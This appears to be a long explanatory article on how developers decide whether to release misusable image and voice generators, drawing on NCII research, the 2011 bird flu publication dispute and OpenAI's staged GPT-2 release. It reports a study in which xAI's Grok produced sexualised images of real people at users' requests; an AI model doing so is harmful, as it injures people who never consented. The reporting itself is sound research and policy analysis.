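# Releasing image and voice generation that can be misused: how AI developers decide

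## The release decision and the harms at stake

Image generators are AI models that produce pictures from written descriptions, and many can also alter a photograph the user supplies. Voice cloning models use a short recording of a person to generate new speech in that person's voice. Both became cheap and convincing in the early 2020s. Illustrators, translators and people who have lost their speech use these tools, but other people use them to make sexual pictures of a classmate or former partner, or to impersonate someone's relative on the phone. The companies and research groups that build these models therefore have to decide whether to release a model, when, to whom, and with which functions.

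Suppose a company has built a photo editor that lets users upload a picture and type what to change, such as removing a parked car or putting the sitter in a winter coat. The editor works equally well if a man copies a colleague's photo from her social media page and asks for something she would never have agreed to. The company receives the same kind of file and written request in both cases, and cannot tell from either who she is or what she wants.

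Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Older forms, such as secret filming or an ex-partner posting a private picture, use real images of the person's body. AI-generated NCII needs only an ordinary photograph. Nudification tools, for example, turn a picture of a clothed person into a nude or sexualised one. NCII that shows a child is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to make or possess in many countries even when it is AI-generated.

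### From withholding to open weights

The company can withhold the editor by keeping the model in-house. It might still publish a description of the results, and it can decide to release the model later. In the meantime, nobody benefits from the editor, and outsiders cannot check what the company reports about the dangers.

A company can also give access to a few partners under contract, such as a museum that restores old portraits or, for a voice model, a clinic whose patients are losing their speech. The company knows who each partner is and can end their access, though it cannot take back what they have already made.

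If the company opens the editor to the public on its own servers, the editor is a hosted model. Users send requests and receive pictures, but the company keeps the model's parameters (the numbers set during training, also called weights). It can filter requests, check each picture before delivery, keep logs, suspend accounts, quickly tighten the rules or shut the feature down. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists most of these measures for DALL-E 2, the image generator that OpenAI released in April 2022. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, including steps taken before release, such as leaving nude pictures out of the training data.

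An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run on their own machine and alter. Once the model is released, the developer cannot see how people use it or recall copies. It can attach a licence that forbids abuse, but Kamachee and colleagues judge such terms effectively unenforceable, and users can remove a filter that comes with the download. Releasing a safer version later doesn't stop the first from working. The developer therefore has no real influence after release and has to act against misuse beforehand.

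People who download a model can also train a copy further to produce something specific, such as a drawing style or a certain person's face. These fine-tuned variants circulate on model-sharing sites, the best known being Civitai and Hugging Face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports 33,804 variants on Civitai tagged as reproducing an identifiable person, about 15% of the models in its dataset.

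Researchers have published this range of options as a formal gradient. In a staged release, a developer moves along it in steps, gathering evidence of misuse between them. The developer can later restrict access to a hosted feature, but it cannot take back open weights. Much of the debate over releasing weights concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

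### One capability, wanted and unwanted uses

Most image generators work by removing noise. During training, developers take millions of captioned pictures, cover each with random speckle, and adjust the model until it can predict the original picture from the speckle and the caption. To generate a picture, the user supplies only a caption. The software starts from pure speckle, and the model removes a little at a time until, after a few dozen steps, it has produced a new picture. Editing applies the same procedure to part of an existing photograph. For example, the software can keep the face and the room but regenerate the jacket, so that the light, folds and posture fit the rest of the photograph.

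To put a convincing winter coat on the sitter, the model must have learned how cloth hangs on a body and how bodies look from that angle. A clothes shop showing one dress on many figures relies on the same ability, and so does the man making a fake nude from his colleague's photograph. What the model can generate under the clothes depends heavily on its training images. Kamachee and colleagues trace the surge of AI-generated NCII after 2022 mainly to a few open-weight models trained on web data containing pornography.

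Voice cloning works by separating what someone says from how they sound. Developers train a model on recordings of many speakers, together with transcripts. Given a short new recording, the model computes a compact numerical description of the voice, including its pitch, timbre and accent, and can then speak any text in that voice. A patient with motor neurone disease can keep talking in their own voice through a computer, and a lecture can be translated into Spanish and still sound like the lecturer. An impostor can use the same recording to imitate the speaker, and the best-known harm from voice generation is the money people lose to cloned voices. Scientists call research dual-use when people do it for good ends but others could use the results to cause harm.

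Developers can still separate the general capability, making realistic pictures or natural speech, from the hazardous function, which is editing a photograph of an identifiable person or copying a voice that the user supplies. A speech service can offer a dozen voices of actors who have agreed to it and accept no recordings from users. An image generator can draw an invented person in a winter coat and refuse uploaded photographs of faces. These products do most of what illustrators and audiobook publishers want, but they don't help the patient, who needs a voice copied, and that is why developers find the hazardous function hard to leave out.

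This separation is dependable only while the developer runs the model. If the weights are open, users can restore the hazardous function. Kamachee and colleagues describe a personalisation method from September 2022 that needed three to five pictures of a person to teach a general image model their likeness, meaning their recognisable face, body or voice.

The wording of a request also does not reliably show whether it is abusive. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) examined 50,041 public conversations on the social network X in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, had generated an image. They manually confirmed 1,526 in which Grok had produced a sexualised image of a real person at a user's request. In 57 of those, the user wrote as if they were the person in the picture. Even with the whole conversation, the researchers could not establish in any individual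 case whether the person had consented. Many requests concerned an outfit or a pose and might have looked harmless on their own. A developer that offers the function to everyone will meet the same difficulty, with requests arriving too fast for manual review. The alternatives are to refuse such edits generally or to obtain the pictured person's consent first.

### Who the victims are

Studies that count images and studies that question people get different answers about gender. In the Grok sample, 80.9% of the people targeted were feminine-presenting, and 85.9% of the conversations concerned a single person. Civitai users can post bounties, which are rewards for a model or picture they want. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) identified 289 bounties for deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people) of women and 31 of men. Only 23 of the 289 were openly sexual,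 so that count measures demand for women's likenesses more than demand for NCII.

In surveys, however, men and boys report more sexual abuse involving digital alteration or AI than women and girls do. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023, with samples representative by age, gender and region. Of these adults, 8.0% said someone had digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way without permission (9.4% of men and 6.6% of women). A later survey specifically about AI, led by Nicola Henry of RMIT University in Australia, found that 7% of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States had experienced AI-generated image-based abuse (10.2% of men and 3.8% of women), according to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse*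 (2026). Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that among almost 2,000 Australians aged 16 to 18, girls experienced more online sexual victimisation overall, but boys were more likely to be targeted when AI was involved.

Both sets of findings can be right. A survey can only count victims who know about the image. Henry's also counted threats to release an image, which men in the ten-country survey reported somewhat more often than women. A count of public posts includes images that their subjects never see, and it counts a popular actress many times. Both methods miss private images that never reach their subjects. It seems that the visible material is mostly of women, and that men are victims more often than it suggests.

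It is uncertain how common the abuse is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said that someone had generated such images of them. The 8.0% above comes from a broader question that also covers older kinds of photo editing. Estimates for young people vary even more. *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) cites one American survey that found 6% of people aged 13 to 20 affected, and another study in which 36.3% of those aged 13 to 17 reported AI-made sexual images of themselves. These estimates are too far apart to support a trend. Children are certainly among the victims. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove CSAM from the internet, reports in *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* that hundreds of under-18s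 have said that nude or sexual imagery of them was fake or manipulated.

Celebrities are a minority of targets. Fontana and colleagues classed 22.7% of Grok's targets as private individuals, 23.9% as celebrities and 25.1% as content creators, though their automatic labels for a person's public role were right only 52% of the time in a manual check. The marketplace MrDeepFakes had a rule limiting targets to well-established celebrities, but Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, found little enforcement of its posted rules. Besides sexual gratification, they list harassment, humiliation and power over an intimate partner among the motives for making sexual deepfakes. In a survey covering all kinds of image-based sexual abuse, AI or not, Umbach and colleagues found that almost half of the perpetrators were current or former partners of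 the victim.

Some perpetrators put very little thought into what they do. Flynn and colleagues interviewed ten Australians who had made, shared or threatened to make or share sexual deepfakes. Several described finding a tool through a search engine, uploading a picture out of curiosity and being surprised at how easy it was. One said, "We thought it was fun." Ten volunteers with reason to play down what they did are weak evidence about perpetrators in general. But if many cases begin this way, even product safeguards that a determined person could get around might prevent some of them. There are few such safeguards at present. In October 2026 the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* reported that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy had access to 135 nudification apps in the two companies' stores, both of which prohibit them.

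### What the images do to the people in them

The largest set of data covers image-based abuse of all kinds. Umbach and colleagues asked victims about their most significant experience, and 61.4% reported at least one harm, while 33.4% reported damage to their mental health. Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report that damage and twice as likely to report other abuse by the same perpetrator. Men more often said they were fine with the experience or found it funny. In Henry's later survey of AI-generated abuse, almost 87% of victims reported at least one effect on their health, relationships, work or finances, and women again reported more serious effects. The two surveys asked about different kinds of abuse, so the gap between 61% and 87% is not evidence that AI images do more damage than real ones.

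In June 2024, Flynn and colleagues interviewed 15 victims of sexual deepfakes, eleven women and four men. Most of the harms they reported matched earlier research on real images: anxiety, shame, heavy drinking, withdrawal from friends, and fear that the picture would resurface in front of an employer. One woman received threats that someone would come to her workplace and kill her mother.

The burden of proving the image false was new. "How do I prove that's not me?" asked one woman, who was thinking of having to explain herself to a male police officer. The man who had made the pictures told her that they did show her and that nobody else would know the difference. Another woman found a fake account of herself on a subscription site for adult content. Her manager followed it, and when she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was her side business. The sample is small and limited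 to people willing to talk, so it cannot show how often any of this happens, but the accounts do show that labelling an image as AI-generated, as developers often propose, addresses only part of the injury. Flynn and colleagues also point to experiments in which people kept relying on a deepfake after being told that it was one.

### Harm to people who never used the product

Products also injure their own users, and companies commonly handle this with warnings, age limits and terms that the customer accepts. These measures assume that the person at risk had some choice. The colleague in the photograph accepted no terms, saw no warning and may never have heard of the editor, and the user cannot consent on her behalf.

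Developers also can't rely on customers complaining or leaving to alert them to this harm, because the customer who causes it got what he wanted and the person he hurt is not a customer. In the ten-country survey, 30.9% of victims had neither reported the abuse nor told anyone, and those who confronted the perpetrator or reported the abuse more often found each step unhelpful than helpful. Among the Australian teenagers, 18.7% of victims of online sexual abuse had told an AI chatbot about it, and 13.2% had told a teacher, doctor, counsellor, police officer or helpline. A developer that waits for complaints will learn about only a small part of the harm, and will learn about it late.

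People cannot easily protect themselves by keeping their pictures offline. Several of the women Flynn and colleagues interviewed had stopped posting pictures or had left social media, which is a harm in itself and a weak defence. In schools, perpetrators have used class photographs and yearbooks.

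## The bird flu papers of 2011: deciding whether to publish dangerous research

In 2011, about a decade before image generators became cheap, biologists argued over a similar release decision. Two research teams wanted to publish experiments in which they had made a deadly influenza virus spread more easily. Governments, journals and an expert board spent months deciding how much of the work others should be allowed to read. The comparison has limits, because a pandemic would do far more harm than a fake photograph, but the same arguments come up when a developer considers releasing an AI model.

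### Two papers and two votes

H5N1 influenza (bird flu) has infected people since 1997. Human infections are rare, and the virus hardly ever passes from one person to another, but by February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the US Congressional Research Service's report *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Health officials feared that the virus would evolve to spread between people and stay just as deadly, so the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, paid several researchers to find out what would make that happen.

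Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison led the two teams. Each team separately altered the virus until it passed through the air between ferrets in different cages. Influenza researchers commonly use ferrets as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier sent his paper to the journal *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. Officials at NIH did not know that the results could be misused until the teams submitted the papers. The government then consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that the US health department had set up after the anthrax letters of 2001.

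The board reviewed the papers in October 2011. Its members agreed unanimously that the journals should publish the general findings but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH announced this on 20 December. The members gave their reasons in *Science* on 31 January 2012, in a statement that also appears in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They judged that full publication would do more harm than good, because a person, organisation or government could use the details to make a virus capable of causing a pandemic worse than the one in 1918. They acknowledged that their recommendation was unprecedented in the life sciences.

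It also had no legal force. The health department endorsed it but had no authority over the journals, and had once failed to dissuade another journal from publishing a paper. Both journals delayed publication voluntarily. On 20 January 2012 the two teams and other influenza researchers announced that they would pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year.

In February, 22 people met at the WHO in Geneva and read the full and shortened versions of the two papers. They preferred full publication and concluded that leaving out the details would not work in this case. Fouchier and Kawaoka presented further data and revised their manuscripts, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and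 conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

The majority had concluded that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because neither seemed to describe a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the results could help officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses and choose vaccine strains. They worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States appeared to withhold useful health information.

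The six dissenters disagreed with the majority about the facts. They thought Fouchier's altered viruses appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain, and that his paper would directly help someone trying to misuse the research. They also doubted the benefit of publishing it, since existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread, and focusing too much on the laboratory changes might distract from others that arose in nature. They were less worried about Kawaoka's virus.

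Participants gave different explanations for the reversal. Kawaoka told Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board had come to better understand the work's value to public health. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, pointed to a change in the board's options in WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. In December, officials had led members to expect a system for sharing the details with scientists who needed them, but in March they told the board that this was impossible. Members who had wanted a middle course now had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, so the second vote is weak evidence that they had come to think the details were harmless.

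### Why nobody could share the details selectively

Export-control law was one obstacle to restricting who could read the papers. Governments require licences to export technology, including information, that could serve as a weapon. American law exempts fundamental research, but only while the researchers share their results openly. Once Fouchier and Kawaoka agreed to limit access, they lost the exemption, which made it hard to show the details to any foreign colleague. International experts at the board's second meeting needed special American and Dutch licences to read the revised papers, and had to hand back their printed copies. American rules also treat showing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which would have caused difficulties for any American laboratory with foreign staff.

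The Dutch government kept its export controls on Fouchier's paper after the American board had approved publication. Fouchier's lawyers thought the work was basic research and therefore exempt, but he applied for and received an export licence before submitting the revised version to *Science*. The paper appeared in June 2012, after Kawaoka's. Elisa Harris, a security scholar at the University of Maryland, saw the case as a useful precedent. She argued in testimony to a National Academies committee that a licence requirement need not amount to a ban, and that it gives officials an orderly legal process for deciding who may see sensitive information (Harris, 2016).

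Freedom-of-information law, which lets the public request federal agencies' documents, would be another plausible obstacle to a government-run system. Its role in the decision is unclear, because Imperiale mentioned only "various legal and security impediments" and the board wrote of complex legal questions without listing them.

Restricted access also raised practical problems. Participants at the WHO meeting could not say who would decide which laboratories qualified, or how to send the information to health agencies in many countries and still keep it confidential. They noted that the teams had used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the journals had removed. Under a 2011 agreement, countries share samples of dangerous influenza viruses and receive a share of the benefits of research on them. Some might have seen restricted access as a breach and stopped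 sending samples. The board nevertheless urged the government to build a system for controlled access before the next such paper arrived.

### From reviewing papers to restricting funds

The board had long argued that scientists should address the risk of misuse early in a project, before a manuscript is ready. The United States adopted that principle in its first policy on dual-use research, issued on 28 March 2012, the day before the second meeting. It required federal agencies to review the work they funded on 15 pathogens and toxins. NIH examined 785 projects and classed ten as research of concern, seven of them on influenza.

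A companion policy in 2014 gave universities and other institutions similar duties. That year the Obama administration also paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, according to the American magazine Reason (2025). Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, as Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments did. In 2017 the first Trump administration issued a framework for overseeing work on potential pandemic pathogens. In 2024 the Biden administration replaced these rules with a broader policy, which was to take effect on 6 May 2025.

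The 2024 policy did not take effect as planned. On 5 May 2025 the White House issued Executive Order 14292, which suspended potentially dangerous federally funded research of this kind and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The office missed the deadline by most of a year.

The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026 and supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Federal agencies may no longer fund "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, if this could have serious consequences for society. When it is uncertain whether a project would have such a result, an agency can fund it only after an independent review body advises that it falls outside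 the definition. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences money for up to five years.

At the end of 2026 the policy is in force but incomplete. Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions, but do not appear to have published it by early December. They have until 16 January 2027 to complete their own implementing rules. The suspension of May 2025 continues until the guidance and the review system are in place.

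The ban covers only federal funding. Privately funded laboratories can still do the work, though the government encourages them to adopt equivalent oversight and an interagency group is considering further measures. Purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, also remains permitted unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. Journal editors still decide what to print, and the government suggests that they consider stricter review.

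Microbiologists have objected to the breadth of the ban. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, that the country should pay for safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat illness (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

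The American government first asked two journals to cut material from two papers, and now refuses to fund such experiments. AI developers can likewise act long before release, when they choose a model's training data and functions.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

In 2019 AI researchers were arguing about whether to publish powerful text generators, after OpenAI released one, GPT-2, in stages. Many borrowed their reasoning from computer security, where people who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker and then publish. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether that reasoning holds for AI. It compares how much a publication helps people who want to cause harm (attackers) with how much it helps people trying to prevent it (defenders).

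How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It helps them most when they are skilled enough to apply a result but could not have discovered it. Which attackers benefit also depends on what is published. A paper describing an idea mainly helps experts, whereas trained model weights help people who could never have paid for the training.

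Publishing information about a danger helps defenders little if they already knew about it. If they did not, the benefit depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether one exists and how easily it spreads. These conditions favour disclosing software flaws. A programmer can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes it entirely, and computers install the fix automatically. Attackers may well have found the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects less than it seems to. There is still reason to wait until defenders are ready. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and were withholding the methods.

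Other vulnerabilities are much harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. For some viruses, such as HIV, decades of research have not produced a vaccine.

In Shevlane and Dafoe's example from AI, criminals committed fraud by using generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful, and no software update can remove it. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but a telephone company would have to analyse private calls, and it would sometimes flag genuine ones. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector. The team behind Grover, a generator of fake news articles, found that the articles their detector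 missed were harder to catch afterwards unless they retrained it on many new examples.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They argued from examples and measured nothing. Their central point about trust in a face or voice is still hard to dispute, and sexual images strengthen it. A bank can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and a family can agree on a password. These measures work because fraud depends on deceiving someone, but a fake nude harms the person shown even if nobody believes it is real.

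### Which of the arguments carry over to generative models

The argument that publication helps defenders, which did much to persuade the board in 2012, applies poorly to image and voice generation. Health officials could hope to use the H5N1 results to recognise a dangerous strain, but someone whose photograph has been altered gains nothing from being able to download the software used to alter it. Social networks could benefit from training filters on a model's output, but a developer can give them that output without releasing the model to everyone.

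Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and economic growth, and warned against treating their framework as a complete assessment. Most of the benefits of an image or voice model are unrelated to security. A developer can reasonably release a model because illustrators and patients will use it, but the developer should then weigh what these users gain against the harm to other people, and not claim that release will make those other people safer.

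The argument that the information is already available is stronger, but it can be taken too far. At the WHO meeting, the claim was that experts could have filled in the missing methods. Repeating the experiments would still have taken considerable skill, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out. Misusing an image model takes much less skill once someone has put it behind a simple website, as the perpetrators whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed had found. So a polished consumer version may add harm even if the method is already published or specialists can already run the model.

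Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common argument that a researcher may as well publish because another group soon will. They think researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to take. This is a good rule when most people in a field are still holding back, since otherwise each can use the others as an excuse. The rule is less convincing when equally capable tools are already free to download. Withholding one more model then deprives legitimate users of something and may protect very few people, so a developer would need evidence of the marginal risk, including what its version adds in quality or ease of use.

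Releasing a model's weights is about as irreversible as publishing a paper. The journals could print the details in June 2012 after withholding them in January, but they could not have made them secret again once printed. This favours caution when the evidence is poor, though waiting can also do harm, and in this case it left health agencies without the full results for months. A hosted model provides the controlled access that officials failed to arrange for the bird flu papers, because its users never obtain the weights.

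However, vetting the users of a public image service is harder than vetting virologists. A university or health ministry can vouch for a few hundred scientists, but nobody can do that for millions of people with a photo editor. Vetting therefore suits only a small group of partners, such as clinics.

Developers of image and voice tools can learn much more from a staged release than the biologists could have. The experts of 2012 disagreed about the probability of a disaster that had never happened, and the Congressional Research Service noted that there was no accepted way to calculate it. The biologists could not have tested the risk by releasing part of the method, because the first serious misuse might have started a pandemic. Image abuse consists of many separate injuries, each serious for the person concerned, so developers can study the misuse that follows a limited release before they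 widen it. However, people will be injured in those early stages.

The bird flu case is least reassuring about who should decide whether to publish. Harris pointed out that everyone responsible for judging the risk had an interest in the work going ahead, because researchers need publications, colleagues on review committees may fear the same scrutiny of their own projects, and editors regard restriction as an attack on a basic principle of science. Even the NSABB relied for its money and staff on NIH, which funds much of the research. In a 2011 survey that Harris cited, only 11 of 127 journal editors had any experience reviewing papers for biosecurity. *Nature* commissioned its own assessment of Kawaoka's paper, and its editors said they would not consider removing key details from any paper in future.

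Harris thought that an international review body, independent of the funders, would do the most to solve this but would be among the hardest remedies to arrange. Still, the bird flu researchers had to deal with a funder, two journals, an advisory board and two governments before they could publish. A company with a new image editor has the same interest in going ahead, plus sales to gain, and can often decide alone to release it.

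## GPT-2: releasing a model in stages

OpenAI made a decision of this kind alone in February 2019. It had trained a language model, GPT-2, on the text of eight million web pages. A language model continues text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and GPT-2 could turn an opening sentence into a page of fairly coherent prose. Getting a good result usually took a few attempts, and the model sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model but withheld the full one.

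*Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement, explained why it was withholding the full model. People could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. They could already do all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that the model would make it cheap. OpenAI knew that other researchers could build an equivalent, but expected its decision to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. It called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. VentureBeat reported that two OpenAI researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, said they were not highly confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones.

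### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, and the larger ones generally wrote more coherent text. It released them from the smallest to the largest.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | The risk was well below that of the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
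| August | 774 million | Useful applications had appeared, and monitoring had found no actual misuse |
| November | 1.5 billion | Readers found its text only slightly more credible than that of the August model, and there was still no strong evidence of misuse |

(Early announcements give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

OpenAI had not announced this timetable in February. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). By then it was considering how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others would publish an equivalent model, and how much demand there was for good uses. By November other groups had released larger models, but OpenAI still completed the last stage to give the field an example of a full staged release.

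### What OpenAI and its partners measured

Between releases, OpenAI worked with four research institutions and gave them the larger models or a secure way to query them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the contract. Partners could not pass the model on, had to report every four weeks, and had to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block a paper only on safety grounds.

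Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed text written by GPT-2. In an early survey, GPT-2 continued a *New York Times* article and a person picked out the better results. In one group, 72% of readers judged these credible, compared with 83% for real *Times* articles. When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, it said that such results had made it more cautious about releasing language models.

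A later survey used samples that nobody had picked by hand. Each of the three larger models wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, each read a story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model, and the last two did not differ significantly. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible, and none said they thought a machine had written it.

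The survey covered a single news story, and readers' belief in it doesn't prove that a propagandist would gain by using GPT-2. OpenAI's use of the scores is also questionable. It cited the small gain from 6.72 for the 774-million version to 6.91 for the full model as a reason to release the full model, but it had released the 774-million version itself three months earlier. The gain over the 355-million version was 0.84, more than four times as large. A developer that compares each version only with its own last release can end up releasing a much more convincing model through steps that each look small.

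OpenAI also tested whether software could recognise GPT-2's text. A simple detector was right 88% of the time on the smallest model and 74% on the largest, where guessing would score 50%. A stronger detector reached about 95% on the full model, but OpenAI thought one in real use would need 99.9% or more. If 1% of a million posts were machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both kinds would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 posts by people.

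A centre that studies terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist writing. The copies produced passages that mostly kept to the ideology and vocabulary of their sources. Grover, the fake-news generator, can also serve as a detector, but it recognised few of these passages as artificial. It hardly ever mislabelled human writing, however, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same network of accounts would be grounds for suspicion. In the post that released the full model, OpenAI reported Middlebury's finding that extremists could misuse GPT-2.

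OpenAI's staff looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They saw people discussing misuse, mostly with little technical understanding, and these discussions had declined by mid-May. By November they had found no code or documentation for misusing the model. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring would miss skilled criminals and state-backed groups, and they knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

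### Objections from other researchers

Many researchers suspected that OpenAI wanted publicity. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) reported accusations of a "media stunt". *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the academic response as largely negative, with critics calling the model nothing special and the secrecy a way to generate hype. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI company fast.ai, nevertheless told Axios that OpenAI had done the right thing but communicated it poorly. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. Clark was defending the staged release as practice for more dangerous models, whereas in February OpenAI had justified it by the dangers of GPT-2 itself.

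Others objected that secrecy held back research. Sam Bowman of New York University called the decision a compromise that slowed researchers down without any real long-term benefit to safety. Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University, argued that large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output, so withholding them delayed countermeasures. OpenAI partly addressed this in May by publishing about 250,000 samples of text from each model size under each of two settings, which let outsiders build detectors without the model. Lawfare credited OpenAI's sharing with trusted partners for reducing the advantage that secrecy gives to large institutions. But OpenAI had only four such partnerships, each of which required long legal negotiations, and they could not replace open access for the whole field.

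Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, questioned whether secrecy was the right defence. Zhang's article there, *OpenAI*, urged the company to publish the model. It distinguished technologies that destroy, such as nuclear weapons, from those that deceive, such as Photoshop. People learned to distrust photographs because everyone knew about Photoshop, and Zhang expected them to learn to distrust generated text in the same way. Zhang would have accepted at most a short delay with a fixed end date. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Zhang's argument is reasonable for fake news but much weaker for fake nudes, which do harm even when nobody is deceived.

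The most damaging objection to the staged release was that others could replicate the model. In August 2019 Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan, another master's student at Brown, released a 1.5-billion-parameter replication, more than two months before OpenAI published the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and stressed that neither student had experience of language modelling. They had repeatedly tried and failed to contact GPT-2's creators about technical details. They also published their own version of the training data that OpenAI had withheld. Their dataset was still getting close to 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

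OpenAI had argued earlier that month that coordination was difficult but possible, because it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 and none had published a full-size model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He reported in *Addendum* that his copy performed significantly worse than the original. This kind of restraint fails as soon as one capable group disagrees, and the Brown group had a respectable reason to disagree.

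### What nine months without visible misuse showed

The lack of misuse is hard to interpret. The delay may have prevented it, GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing, or people may have misused it without being noticed. OpenAI had no comparison that could separate these explanations, but the Brown replication offers a rough one. From late August anybody could download a similar model of the same size, and OpenAI, which was monitoring for misuse, had still found none by November. This is some evidence against the view that withholding the original prevented misuse. OpenAI also noted that it was still hard to get consistently convincing messages out of language models without a person checking them.

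Staging the release produced evidence that would otherwise have come later or not at all. In February OpenAI could only list possible misuses. By November it had figures on how credible the model's text was and how well it could be detected, and a demonstration with extremist text. It is less clear that these findings could have changed the outcome. In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use could plausibly alter its plan for the full model, but it did not say which findings or how much misuse. It also could not have undone a stage that went wrong, because all four releases were downloads.

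### Structured access

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, discusses this weakness in *Structured Access* (2022). He classes GPT-2's release as "selective disclosure", in which a developer chooses what information to share and what to withhold. OpenAI shared smaller, less capable models in the hope that they would be less dangerous, but they were worse at everything, including what honest users wanted.

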